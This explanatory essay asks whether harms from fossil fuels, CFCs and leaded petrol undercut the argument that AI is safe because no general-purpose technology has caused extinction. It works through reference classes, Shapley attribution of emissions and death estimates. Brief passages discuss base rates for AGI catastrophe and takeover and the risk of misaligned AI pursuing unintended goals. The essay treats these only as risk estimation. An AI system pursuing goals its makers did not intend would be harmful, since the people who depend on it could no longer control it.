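# Climate change, ozone depletion and leaded fuel as blemishes on the safety record of general-purpose technologies

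## What is the safety-record argument, and what would count against it?

Economists call a technology general-purpose when most of the economy comes to use it, it keeps improving, and it prompts further inventions in the fields that adopt it. Steam power and electricity are the textbook examples, and many economists now include artificial intelligence (AI). In the safety-record argument, some people infer from this resemblance that AI probably will not cause human extinction, because no general-purpose technology has done so.

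Most critics answer that AI is unlike anything before it. Others accept the comparison but question whether the record is as clean as it looks. People have burned coal, oil and gas on a large scale for two centuries, which has warmed the planet. They released chemicals that thinned the ozone layer, and for decades they put lead in petrol. Humanity has survived, and the argument strictly requires only that, but survival is a weak standard for calling a record safe.

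### Which technologies are on the record

The term "general-purpose technology" comes from the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, whose paper circulated in 1992 and appeared in a journal in 1995. Cave, Waterson and Battisti (2023), in *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure*, say that paper rests on two features of these technologies, generality of purpose and "innovation complementarity". The second means that a general-purpose technology opens opportunities that other people must complete with their own inventions. For example, factories once ran their machines off a central drive shaft, so the machines that needed the most power had to stand near it. Once each machine had its own electric motor, engineers could arrange the machines in the order of the work, which helped to make Ford's assembly line possible.

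Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey (2018) later tightened the definition in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, which gives six tests. The technology must develop together with a cluster of others that support it. It must enable many later inventions, and some of those must change society and politics as well as production. It must have no close substitutes, which excludes the felt-tipped pen. It must also have uses across the economy, and it must start out crude and grow more complex. Bekar and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary is vague. The electronic computer clearly failed these tests in 1950 and clearly passed them by 1990, but nobody can name the year when it began to pass them.

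In their 2005 book *Economic Transformations*, the same three economists counted 24 such technologies in all of history:

- before the modern era: the domestication of plants, the domestication of animals, the smelting of ore, the wheel, writing, bronze, iron and the water wheel;
- in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries: the three-masted sailing ship and printing;
- in the eighteenth and nineteenth: the factory system, the steam engine, railways, the iron steamship, the internal combustion engine and electricity;
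- since 1900: the automobile, the airplane, mass production, the computer, lean production, the internet, biotechnology and nanotechnology.

The count of 24 general-purpose technologies in *Economic Transformations* is open to dispute. In his review of the book, the economic historian Joel Mokyr (2006) pointed out that the list includes ships but not screws, which go into almost any mechanical device. Other scholars recognise only steam, electrification and, with more doubt, information technology since the Industrial Revolution. The choice of list changes the evidence for the safety-record argument. The long list provides two dozen technologies that humanity has survived, but many of them, such as writing, bronze and the water wheel, belong to societies too small and scattered to damage the whole planet. The short list provides only two or three, and steam and electrification both ran largely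 on coal.

Industrial chemistry is not among the 24, which could take chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerant and spray-can gases that damaged the ozone layer, off the record. However, in *Chemical engineering as a general purpose technology*, the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg (1998) proposed that the discipline belongs in the class, and traced it from its roots in the science of chemistry to the rise of the petrochemical industry. Cave and colleagues also reject the "no close substitutes" test, because electricity is a general-purpose technology even though it competed with gas for the household market in the 1930s. Without that test, it is easier to include chemical engineering.

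Some of the damage from CFCs can also be attributed to electricity. Bekar and colleagues list the refrigerator among the inventions that electricity made possible, and anyone who credits electricity with the refrigerator should also hold it responsible for the CFCs that leaked from refrigerators. But spray cans released CFCs without needing electricity, so the case for counting CFCs in full still depends on accepting chemistry as a general-purpose technology. Climate change and leaded fuel are easier to attribute to general-purpose technologies, because steam engines, power stations and motor vehicles burned the fossil fuels, and leaded petrol went into the internal combustion engine.

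The definition doesn't mention harm, which helps the argument because nobody picked the cases for being safe. But it does require wide adoption, and societies are slow to adopt anything that kills on a large scale from the start. Nuclear technology is missing from the 24, although the economist Vernon Ruttan counted nuclear energy as general-purpose in a 2006 book on military procurement. The class therefore probably leans towards technologies whose damage came late or was hard to see, the kind of damage that a count of extinctions is least likely to capture.

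### The argument, step by step

Written out, the safety-record argument has four premises:

1. People have brought many general-purpose technologies into wide use.
2. None of those technologies caused human extinction.
3. AI is a general-purpose technology, and it resembles the others in whatever respects matter for extinction.
4. The frequency of an outcome among similar past cases is a good guide to its probability in the next case.

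The conclusion is that AI is unlikely to cause extinction. The second premise is true. The fourth is ordinary forecasting practice. It relies on a reference class, which is the set of past cases a forecaster considers comparable to the one in question, and a base rate, which is how often the outcome occurred in that set. For example, to predict whether a kitchen renovation will run over budget, it helps to ask first how often other people's renovations did. Daniel Kahneman and other psychologists have found that this "outside view" tends to be more accurate than reasoning from the details of the case alone.

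The bare argument, that the world has never ended before, seems to appear mostly in conversation and online threads. The nearest thing to a worked version is in Zach Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, a collection of base rates for the risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people across the board. He started from a timeline of historic inventions rather than the 24 general-purpose technologies, and kept the inventions for which he could tell a story, from the standpoint of the time, that ended in something like extinction. He then estimated the risk from the next such invention, given that none had caused extinction. His estimates ranged from about 0.6% to 6.3% over fifty years, depending on how he counted the inventions. He suspects that these figures are too high, since they ignore everything else known about human survival, including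 that it has lasted hundreds of thousands of years. Even so, few people would call the risk he infers from a clean record safe.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is a better-known comparison of AI with past technology, but its lesson from history is about adoption. It groups AI with electricity and the internet, and says outright that "normal" technologies can transform the world. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that new technologies spread over decades because organisations and habits change slowly, so institutions have time to shape the result. They conclude that people can and should keep control of AI as a tool, without drastic policy or a technical breakthrough.

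Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment (disaster from an AI system that pursues goals its makers did not intend) by far the most speculative risk they discuss. By "speculative" they mean that it is uncertain whether the true risk is zero, and that further research could settle the matter. This is a claim about the state of the evidence, not a probability inferred from a count of past technologies that did not cause extinction, so their position does not fail if the safety record turns out to be blemished. But their reassurance does rely on institutions adapting in time, and the history of slow harms bears directly on whether they will.

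They also do not deny that AI can do ordinary kinds of damage. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, notes that their argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes, lost jobs or environmental effects. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* makes a different argument from the past, which also does not use extinction counts. It presents AI as a further stage of a "Long Industrial Revolution" that began two centuries ago and brought enormous shocks.

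### Choosing the comparison

The argument depends most on its third premise, because AI belongs to many classes at once. It is a technology, and it may also be a new kind of agent, a consumer product, or one of the many things people have said could end the world. Freitas-Groff worked out a fifty-year figure for each of these classes, and the figures vary widely.

| Reference class | What he measured | Range | Weighted average |
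|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more capable species | Share of other species that die out | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
| Earlier threatening inventions | Extinctions caused, which is none so far | 0.6 to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share of cars, drugs and meat with a serious defect | near 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems to date | Reported incidents, extrapolated to eight billion deaths | 0 to 0.1% | 0.07% |
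| Known extinction threats | Estimates for asteroids, supernovae, bioweapons and the like | 0 to 0.056% | 0.005% |

The highest average is more than a thousand times the lowest. The consumer-product row measures defects, which are far less severe than extinction, and Freitas-Groff calls the extrapolation from AI incidents very tenuous. He writes that earlier technologies are perhaps the most obvious class for AGI, but he gives that class far less weight than the arrival of a capable species. The high figures for that second class come from large animals that died out soon after humans reached them.

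Critics of the method call this "reference-class tennis" because each side picks the class that suits it and the dispute falls back on intuition. Freitas-Groff partly agrees, but replies that some classes are still more plausible than others and that the method at least makes clear which comparison an estimate depends on. He treats a base rate as a starting point to be adjusted by argument. That seems right, and it means that citing technology's safety record can't settle a discussion of AI risk.

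The most direct objection to the third premise is that AI belongs to no existing class of technology. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that slow adoption reflects how institutions work and reveals little about the technology they are adopting. It also argues that every earlier general-purpose technology gave human minds better tools, whereas AI does the thinking itself and could in time do almost any kind of labour. The essay adds that reasoning from continuity, taken far enough, is unsound because it would rule out any change larger than the largest so far.

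Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a similar argument in testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, published on openparliament.ca. He said that many people who warned about past general-purpose technologies were wrong, but some were right, and nuclear weapons turned out to be real. He also said that a system that could "automate the process of automation" would be different in kind.

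These replies establish that AI has a property the earlier technologies lacked. The safety record cannot settle whether that property matters for extinction, because no earlier technology had it. Supporters of the objection also sometimes overlook that if AI is outside the class, the class's failures are no more a warning about AI than its successes are a reassurance. Anyone who cites climate change or leaded petrol as a reason to worry about AI accepts that the comparison holds to some extent.

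### What "nothing went wrong" leaves out

Even if AI does belong with steam and electricity, the second premise is narrower than it sounds. The claim that no technology has caused extinction is easily mistaken for the claim that nothing went badly wrong, which covers at least four different outcomes.

Extinction is the death of every human being. It is the only one of the four that appears in the argument, and the only one that people could never find in their own history, because no one would be left to record it. Existential catastrophe is broader and includes any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a collapse without recovery.

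A global catastrophe is an event or process that kills or ruins the lives of a substantial share of humanity. People can survive one and count it afterwards. The threshold for "substantial" is a choice, and whether a technology counts as having caused a global catastrophe can depend on that choice alone, so any figure for global catastrophes means little without its threshold.

A near-miss is a case that would have become a global catastrophe if one or a few circumstances had differed. The label is a claim about events that never took place, so anyone who uses it has to name the circumstances and show what would have followed. It is easy to overuse, but a tally of disasters leaves near-misses out.

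A slow harm is damage that builds up over years or decades and spreads over many people, with no single event to mark it. It may be modest, add up to a global catastrophe, or be a near-miss that someone stopped in time. Because it has no single date or site, it seldom appears in lists of disasters, even when it kills more people than the disasters listed.

A technology can have a poor safety record without having caused human extinction. How much its other harms should change a forecast of extinction is a separate, hard question. Carbon dioxide from the coal, oil and gas that powered steam engines, vehicles and power stations is still heating the planet. CFCs, which manufacturers sold as safe refrigerants and propellants, drifted into the upper atmosphere and destroyed part of the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. Oil and car companies added lead, a nerve poison, to petrol to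 make engines run smoothly, and the exhaust put it into the air that nearly everyone breathed. Four products of mining and industrial chemistry also spread through homes, workplaces and food chains before regulators acted against them: the insecticide DDT, the electrical insulating fluids called PCBs, asbestos, and the non-stick and water-repellent compounds called PFAS.

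## Which technologies caused climate change?

Climate change is harder to attribute to one technology than ozone depletion or lead pollution is, because several technologies burned the same fuels. Attributing it requires covering the whole industrial era, because warming depends more on the total carbon dioxide (CO2) people have ever emitted than on emissions in any one year.

### Why the total matters

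Methane, another greenhouse gas, mostly breaks down in the air within a decade or so, but carbon dioxide leaves the atmosphere only when plants, soils and the ocean take it up. Part of what people emit today will still be in the air in a thousand years. *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (Friedlingstein, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that over the past decade the ocean absorbed 29% of emissions and the land 21%, while the other half stayed in the air.

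Temperature rises almost in a straight line with total CO2 emissions because two effects roughly cancel. Each extra tonne traps slightly less heat than the one before, because the CO2 already in the air absorbs much of the radiation that the new tonne could have absorbed. But a larger share of each extra tonne stays in the air, because the ocean and the land take up proportionally less as the gas accumulates and the planet warms. Friedlingstein and colleagues estimate about 0.1 °C of warming for every 180 billion tonnes of CO2, which people emit in a little over four years at current rates.

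A tonne of CO2 from a Lancashire cotton mill in 1850 has warmed today's climate about as much as a tonne from a power station in 2015. Old emissions still contribute to warming, though there were far fewer of them.

### What people burned and cleared

Between 1850 and 2024, fossil fuels and cement put about 1,800 billion tonnes of CO2 into the air, and land clearing added about 900 billion. Friedlingstein and colleagues give these totals as 495 billion and 250 billion tonnes of carbon, and each tonne of carbon makes 3.664 tonnes of CO2.

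| Source, 1850–2024 | Billion tonnes of CO2 | Share of fossil emissions | Share of all emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 835 | 46% | 31% |
| Oil | 635 | 35% | 23% |
| Natural gas | 270 | 15% | 10% |
| Cement (from the limestone itself) | 55 | 3% | 2% |
| Flaring of waste gas | 20 | 1% | 1% |
| Land-use change, mostly deforestation | 915 | – | 34% |

As a rough check, 2,730 billion tonnes at 0.1 °C per 180 billion tonnes comes to about 1.5 °C, compared with the 1.36 °C of warming attributed to human activity by 2024. The two figures need not match exactly, since methane has added to the warming and sulphate particles, largely from burning coal, have masked some of it.

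The fossil figure is accurate to about 5%, but the land figure is much less certain. The three models behind it give totals from 210 to 290 billion tonnes of carbon, and a separate family of vegetation models gives only 160 billion. The fossil total may be slightly low. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) reports that the latest edition of the budget raised its estimate of past fossil emissions by around 0.3 billion tonnes a year, largely because researchers now think that old cement reabsorbs less CO2 than they had assumed.

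Coal's lead comes partly from past emissions, but it was also the largest source in 2024, producing 41% of fossil emissions, compared with 32% from oil and 21% from gas. For 2026, the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* projects 38.2 billion tonnes of CO2 from fossil fuels and cement. That is a fall of 0.4%, much of it due to the Iran conflict's effect on oil supplies. Land use is projected to add 5.1 billion tonnes, bringing the total to a record 43.3 billion.

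Neither these figures nor figures by sector show emissions by technology. The IPCC, the United Nations panel that assesses climate science, assigns emissions from electricity and heat either to the sector that releases them or to the sector that uses the energy. Emissions from a coal plant that lights an office, for example, can count under energy supply or under buildings. The panel's 2022 assessment attributes 34% of all greenhouse gas emissions in 2019 to energy supply by the first method and 12% by the second. Under the second method, industry's share rises from 24% to 34% and that of buildings from 6% to 16%. Transport accounts for about 15% and farming, forestry and other land use for 22% by either method.

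### Steam and electricity burn the same coal

The CO2 from coal power is hard to attribute to a single general-purpose technology. A coal-fired power station boils water to make steam, which spins a turbine that drives a generator feeding the grid. Most of the world's coal power is still generated with steam. Coal produced 34% of the world's electricity in 2025, more than any other source, according to the International Energy Agency's *Global Energy Review 2026*. Steam and electrification are joint causes of the CO2, because the coal would have generated no electricity without the turbine, and nobody would have built the turbine without the grid and its customers.

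An example with invented figures shows how much the answer depends on how joint causes are treated. Suppose the world emits 100 tonnes of CO2, of which 45 come from coal-fired electricity, 30 from combustion engines, and 25 from steam and heat that factories use directly.

An analyst can attribute emissions by engine, meaning the machine that turned the fuel into motion or heat, or by end use, meaning the form the energy took when somebody used it. Either method counts every tonne once. The first attributes 70 tonnes to steam (45 from power stations and 25 from factories), 30 to combustion engines and none to electricity. The second attributes 25 tonnes to steam, 30 to combustion and 45 to electricity.

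A third analyst might split the shared 45 tonnes equally, and there is a general method that justifies doing so. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a coalition among its members, and economists now use it to share out costs as well. The idea is to let the causes arrive one at a time, charge each with the emissions that its arrival adds, and average the result over every possible order of arrival. In symbols, with *n* causes, the share of cause *i* is

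φ(*i*) = (1/*n*!) × the sum, over all orders, of [v(causes before *i*, plus *i*) − v(causes before *i*)],

where v is the number of tonnes that a given set of causes would emit without the others.

In the example, steam alone would emit 25 tonnes, electricity alone would emit nothing, and the two together would emit 70. Combustion engines add 30 tonnes whenever they arrive. If steam comes before electricity, steam adds 25 tonnes and electricity adds 45. If electricity comes before steam, electricity adds nothing and steam adds 70. Steam comes before electricity in half of the six possible orders, so steam's share is (25 + 70) / 2 = 47.5 tonnes and electricity's is (45 + 0) / 2 = 22.5.

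| Method (invented figures, tonnes) | Steam | Combustion engine | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| By engine | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| By end use | 25 | 30 | 45 |
| Equal split of joint causes (Shapley value) | 47.5 | 30 | 22.5 |

Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that meets four conditions. The shares must add up to the total, interchangeable causes must get equal shares, a cause that adds nothing must get nothing, and when two totals are combined, each cause's share must be the sum of its shares of the two. These conditions are attractive, and they make the equal split more than a compromise between the other two methods.

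The Shapley value still depends on two judgements that the analyst must make, and the more obvious one is which causes to list. Suppose the analyst counts electric appliances as a separate cause from the grid, since nobody would generate power if nobody used it. The 45 tonnes then have three joint causes, each assigned 15. Electricity's share, counting both the grid and appliances, rises from 22.5 tonnes to 30, although only the list of causes has changed.

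The shares also depend on what would have happened without electricity. The calculation above assumes that the 45 tonnes would never have been emitted. But factories ran on their own steam engines before they had electric motors, and without a grid they would probably have kept them. If those engines would have emitted 20 tonnes, electricity's share falls to 12.5 tonnes and steam's rises to 57.5. Emissions could also have been higher without the grid, because small engines waste more coal than large power stations. If the factories would have emitted 60 tonnes to do the same work, electricity's share is minus 7.5 tonnes, meaning that its arrival reduced emissions on average. A historian would need to know how much work people would have done without the grid, and nobody can observe that.

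Some technologies are hard to classify. The list of 24 general-purpose technologies includes the "steam engine", which may or may not cover the steam turbine, a different machine that engineers developed in the 1880s largely to drive generators. Classifying the turbine under electricity moves the 45 tonnes there, even when counting by engine. Gas-fired plants, which made 21% of the world's electricity in 2025, are even harder to classify. Many of them burn gas in a turbine that is a kind of combustion engine, then use the hot exhaust to raise steam for another turbine, so all three technologies contribute. Some fossil carbon comes from none of the three. People burned coal to heat their homes before there were steam engines, and cement kilns release CO2 from limestone whatever fuel heats them.

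### Whether steam had to win

Some historians object to blaming technologies at all, because people chose to adopt them. The best-known version of this argument concerns the cotton industry in Britain, where large-scale coal burning took off. In 1850 the United Kingdom still produced 62% of the world's fossil CO2.

In *Fossil Capital* (2016), the Swedish scholar Andreas Malm argued that British mill owners switched from water wheels to steam engines in the second quarter of the nineteenth century even though water power was plentiful and usually cheaper. In his account, they did so to gain more control over labour. A water mill had to stand by a suitable river, often in a remote valley where the owner had to house the workers and could not easily replace them. A steam-powered mill could stand in a town where many people were looking for work. Rivers also ran low in dry spells, and owners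 had made up the lost time with very long working days. Once Parliament began to limit working hours, an engine that ran on demand became more valuable.

Malm's account goes against an older explanation based on resources and prices. The historian E. A. Wrigley held that an economy drawing its energy from wood, crops, animals and streams could grow only so far, and that coal allowed growth beyond that limit. Robert Allen, an economic historian, stressed that Britain had unusually high wages and unusually cheap coal, which made it worth paying for machines that replaced labour with fuel. In a 2024 paper, Tara Jonell and colleagues reconstructed river flows in the Mersey basin around Manchester, the centre of the cotton trade. They found that the Manchester area was short of water power, although Britain as a whole had plenty to spare. This weakens Malm's claim about cost where it matters most,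 but it leaves room for his point about labour, since owners still had to decide to build near workers in an area short of water power.

Malm and Wrigley disagree more about why mill owners adopted steam than about how much coal it burned. If Malm is right, mill owners chose coal over a workable alternative, whereas if Wrigley is right, they had little alternative and there would have been fewer mills without steam. Either way, Britain would have burned much less coal without steam engines, so steam engines are still responsible for their share of the emissions. But Malm's argument changes the lesson, because it implies that the harm came from how particular people with particular incentives used steam engines, and was not built into the technology.

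The mills also account for very little of total emissions. Global fossil emissions averaged 9.8 billion tonnes of carbon a year between 2015 and 2024, so that decade produced about a fifth of everything emitted since 1850. By then coal was mainly burned in power stations and heavy industry, so Malm's account of cotton explains how reliance on fossil fuels began better than why it grew so large.

### Electricity is also the way out

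Electricity is the hardest of the three technologies to judge because it is also the main route away from fossil fuels. An electric motor can run on power from any source that feeds the grid, while a petrol engine needs petrol or a very similar fuel. Renewables and nuclear power supplied 43% of the world's electricity in 2025, the highest share in fifty years. *Cost-effective electrification could raise electricity share to 35 per cent by 2035* (Das, 2026) describes a special report by the agency, which finds that electricity's share of the energy people use directly could grow from 23% to about 35% by 2035, and that this would cut demand for oil.

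Estimates of the emissions that electricity has already helped avoid depend on what it is compared with. The IEA calculates that the solar, wind and nuclear power, electric cars and heat pumps added since 2019 avoided about 3 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2025. Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Global carbon emissions and decarbonization in 2025*, estimate that clean electricity avoided 10.3 billion tonnes that year. The larger figure presumably counts all clean generation, including old dams and reactors, and assumes that fossil fuels would otherwise have supplied the power. Deng and colleagues also found that power sector emissions fell by 0.9% in 2025, while global emissions from fossil fuels and industry rose by 0.7%.

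Switching from petrol to electric cars saves much more carbon in the United Kingdom, which closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024, than in India, where coal still makes 71% of the electricity. Worldwide, electric cars avoided only about 100 million tonnes of emissions in 2025, partly because power stations burned extra coal and gas to charge them.

Avoided emissions don't cancel past ones, however. Carbon dioxide from the coal that power stations burned in the twentieth century is still warming the planet, and a clean grid in 2050 would not remove it. It seems fair to count electricity's share of the damage against it and to record separately that it now helps to reduce emissions. The combustion engine has a much smaller part in that effort, since most plans for cutting its emissions involve replacing it.

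### Land clearing came first

People were clearing forests for crops and pasture thousands of years before the steam engine. The palaeoclimatologist William Ruddiman has argued that early farmers raised CO2 levels enough to affect the climate, though many of his colleagues attribute most of that early rise to natural changes in the ocean. The industrial-era record is clearer. Friedlingstein and colleagues report that deforestation and other land-use changes caused most of the initial rise in CO2 above pre-industrial levels, and that fossil fuels became the dominant source only from around 1950. Emissions from the two sources were about equal in the first half of the twentieth century, according to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to new record in 2025*, but land use made up only about 10% of emissions in 2025.

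About a third of the cumulative total therefore doesn't clearly belong to steam, combustion or electricity. On the list of 24 it would fall under the domestication of plants and of animals, which people don't usually have in mind when they praise technology's safety record. But some of the land-use carbon also belongs to engines, because railways and steamships carried grain and timber from newly cleared land to distant markets, and tractors and chainsaws sped up the clearing. No available figure shows how much.

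### One, two or three marks

The number of technologies blamed for the fossil part of climate change depends on the method. Climate change is a single harm, so a forecaster can count it once, against the technology with the largest share. In the invented example, that is steam if shares are assigned by engine or by equal split, and electricity if they are assigned by end use. A forecaster can instead count it against every technology with a substantial share. Assigning shares by engine then gives two technologies, steam and the combustion engine, and the other two methods add electricity as a third.

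Climate change counts against one to three of the entries on the list of 24, or between 4% and 12.5%. Railways, iron steamships, automobiles and airplanes are also on that list, but they run on the engines and grids already counted, so including them would count the same carbon twice. The shortest list has only steam, electrification and information technology. It omits the combustion engine, so climate change counts against one or two of its three entries. Even when climate change counts against three entries, all three add to the same stock of CO2 in the air, so they are not independent failures.

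## How large is the harm from burning fossil fuels?

Burning coal, oil and gas harms people mainly because the carbon dioxide warms the planet and the smoke and exhaust damage hearts and lungs. Air pollution kills far more people today than warming does, though arguments about global catastrophe are mostly about warming.

### Warming so far, and where it is heading

Scientists measure warming against the average temperature of 1850–1900. *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026), from the WMO, the United Nations weather agency, reports about 1.47 °C of warming for January to September 2026. That figure includes natural swings such as El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific that releases heat from the ocean. The agency expects the current El Niño to reach record strength by December. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, 2026) estimates that people had caused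 1.37 °C of warming by 2025, and that this human-caused warming was growing by 0.27 °C a decade, matching the fastest rate on record.

The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) compares governments' promises with their emissions every year. Its October 2026 edition projects 2.8 °C of warming by 2100 under current policies and 2.6 °C if governments also deliver their latest pledges in full, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). Climate Action Tracker, an independent research group, projects 2.7 °C under current policies, with a range from 2.2 to 3.4 °C, in its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026). The IPCC's most recent synthesis, from 2023, projected 3.2 °C based on policies in force at the end of 2020.

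The tracker's 2.7 °C is a central estimate, while UNEP's headline numbers are levels that warming has a 66% chance of staying below. So even if policies develop as UNEP's modellers assume, there is about a one in three chance that warming will exceed 2.8 °C.

The outlook was much worse a decade ago. Policies in place when governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015 pointed to "just below 4C" of warming (Tandon and Keating, *UNEP*, 2025). Climate Action Tracker's *Historical Progress* puts the 2015 projection at 3.6 °C. According to the executive summary of UNEP's latest report (reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report*, 2026), the outlook improved partly because fossil fuel use grew more slowly than forecasters expected, and solar and wind power grew faster than even the most optimistic of them had predicted.

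UNEP's projection for current policies fell from 3.1 °C to 2.8 °C between its 2024 and 2025 editions, but 0.1 °C of that drop came from changes in method. The tracker's estimate has stayed at 2.6 or 2.7 °C since 2021. UNEP's most optimistic case, in which governments meet every pledge and net-zero target, rose from 1.9 °C to 2.1 °C this year. Joeri Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist who contributed to the report, attributes this rise mainly to the United States abandoning climate policies.

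### Deaths from warming

Death certificates don't list climate change as a cause, so researchers estimate its death toll by comparing the real world with a simulated one that people had not warmed. For a 2021 paper in *Nature Climate Change*, Ana Vicedo-Cabrera and colleagues collected daily deaths and temperatures from 732 places in 43 countries, and estimated how quickly deaths rise in each place as the weather gets hotter. They then calculated heat deaths using climate simulations with and without human emissions. They attributed 37% of warm-season heat deaths between 1991 and 2018 to human emissions, or about 9,700 a year in those places. Scaled up to the whole world, that is roughly 100,000 a year, but the scaling is rough because the data cover little of Africa or South Asia.

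Warming kills through hunger and disease as well as heat. In 2014 the World Health Organization compared futures with and without climate change and projected that it would cause about 250,000 extra deaths a year between 2030 and 2050. Undernutrition in children accounted for 95,000 of them, malaria for 60,000, diarrhoea for 48,000 and heat among older people for 38,000. The modellers assumed that poor countries would keep getting richer and healthier, which lowers the total, and they left out war and economic collapse. In 2024 the biologist Colin Carlson extended an older calculation of the same kind and estimated that climate change had caused about four million deaths since 2000.

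Some larger numbers in the news count all deaths from heat, including those that would have happened without warming. The *2025 Report* of the Lancet Countdown, an international group that tracks climate and health, estimated that heat killed an average of 546,000 people a year between 2012 and 2021. WHO's *Climate change is a growing health emergency, Lancet Countdown warns* (2026) summarises the group's newest report, which finds that heat deaths are now rising faster than they were a decade ago.

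Cold still kills more people than heat does, which makes it harder to count the deaths caused by warming. Qi Zhao and colleagues estimated in 2021 that cold accounted for about 4.6 million deaths a year between 2000 and 2019, and heat for about 490,000. Over those two decades the share of deaths linked to cold fell by more than the share linked to heat rose. Warming may therefore have reduced deaths from temperature so far, although better heating and medicine probably explain some of the fall. This is little reassurance about later in the century, when most of the extra heat deaths are likely to be in hot, poor countries where warming can prevent few deaths from cold.

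The total also depends heavily on how much the planet warms. Daniel Bressler (2021), in *The Mortality Cost of Carbon*, added temperature-related deaths to a standard model of the climate and the economy. The model projected 83 million extra deaths between 2020 and 2100 with about 4.1 °C of warming by 2100, and 9 million with 2.4 °C. If that relationship is roughly right, the fall in projected warming since 2015 could mean tens of millions fewer deaths.

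### Deaths from smoke and exhaust

Burning fuel releases fine particles less than 2.5 micrometres across (PM2.5), which are small enough to pass from the lungs into the blood. They raise the risk of heart disease, stroke and lung disease. A "premature" death from air pollution is one that occurs earlier than it would have in cleaner air. Researchers estimate the number of these deaths statistically, because doctors can rarely tell which patients the pollution killed.

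Karn Vohra and colleagues published the highest well-known estimate in 2021. They used an atmospheric model to work out how much of the world's PM2.5 came from fossil fuels, and attributed 10.2 million deaths a year to that pollution at 2012 levels. China then cut its pollution sharply, and their estimate for 2018 was 8.7 million, nearly one in five deaths worldwide. Jos Lelieveld and colleagues estimated 5.1 million a year for 2019 in a 2023 *BMJ* paper, even though they included ozone as well as particles.

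Both teams had to calculate how many deaths would not have occurred without the fossil part of the pollution:

attributable deaths = D × [1 − RR(without fossil fuels) / RR(actual)],

where D is the number of deaths recorded and RR is the death rate at a given level of pollution, relative to clean air. The exposure-response curve gives RR for each level. Researchers know its shape fairly well for the moderately polluted air of North America and Europe, where most of the long-term studies took place, but much less well for the dirtiest air in Asia, where the most people die.

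The estimated death toll depends heavily on the curve relating PM2.5 to death rates, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose 100,000 adults die each year in a city whose air holds 40 micrograms of PM2.5 per cubic metre, half of it from fossil fuels. Suppose also that two curves both show a 20% higher death rate at 20 micrograms. If the first curve shows a 40% increase at 40 micrograms, fossil fuels cause 100,000 × (1 − 1.20/1.40), or about 14,300 deaths. If the second flattens and shows only a 28% increase, they cause 6,250. Vohra and colleagues used a curve from a pooled analysis of earlier studies, which gave a larger response than the flatter curves in common use. They acknowledged the uncertainty at high levels, and the statistical interval around their estimate of 10.2 million deaths runs from minus 47 million to plus 17 million.

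Estimates also depend on the year of the pollution, the deaths to which the analyst applies the curve, and the level of pollution treated as harmless. Vohra and colleagues' main estimate used 2012, near the peak of China's pollution, and covered deaths from all causes among people over 14. Erin McDuffie and colleagues (2021) counted deaths from only six groups of diseases and assumed no harm below a level somewhere between 2.4 and 5.9 micrograms. They attributed just over one million deaths in 2017 to fossil fuels.

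| Estimate | Year of pollution | Deaths a year from fossil fuels |
|---|---|---|
| Vohra and colleagues | 2012 | 10.2 million |
| Vohra and colleagues | 2018 | 8.7 million |
| Lelieveld and colleagues | 2019 | 5.1 million |
| Lancet Countdown | 2022 | 2.5 million |
| McDuffie and colleagues | 2017 | 1.05 million |

Joint causes also complicate the estimate, as they do with steam and electricity. On the flattening curve in the example, pollution from all sources causes about 21,900 deaths. An analyst who assigns half of them to fossil fuels, because fossil fuels supplied half the particles, gets about 10,900 deaths instead of 6,250. The smaller figure is the better guide to what phasing out fossil fuels alone would achieve, since the other 20 micrograms would remain.

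The most defensible estimate seems to be that burning fossil fuels causes a few million deaths a year. Even the lowest estimate is several times higher than most estimates of current deaths from warming.

Sulphate particles from burning fossil fuels damage people's lungs, but they also mask some of the warming by reflecting sunlight. Governments that clean up the air therefore save lives almost at once but expose some of the masked warming. Forster attributes the recent fast warming partly to a decline in this masking.

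### Was climate change nearly a catastrophe?

Kemp and ten colleagues (2022), in *Climate Endgame*, argued that researchers had neglected the worst outcomes, concentrating increasingly on warming of 1.5 and 2 °C even though much higher warming remained possible. Emissions could exceed expectations, the climate could prove more sensitive to them, or warming could set off further warming, for example by breaking up the low clouds that shade the oceans. They also thought the harms would probably worsen one another. Crop failures in several regions at once could lead to famine, migration and war, and a society weakened in this way would cope worse with a pandemic or a nuclear exchange. Because nobody could rule out such a chain of events, they wanted the IPCC to write a special report on catastrophic climate change.

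In a scenario with high emissions and rapid population growth, about two billion people could live in places with an average annual temperature above 29 °C by 2070, compared with some 30 million now.

Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie objected to such scenarios in a reply, *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*. They argued that emissions were already well below those in the highest scenarios, and that researchers had hardly neglected extreme warming, since thousands of studies had relied on those scenarios. Kemp and colleagues answered that moderate emissions could cause high warming if the climate is sensitive enough, and that emissions after 2100 are highly uncertain.

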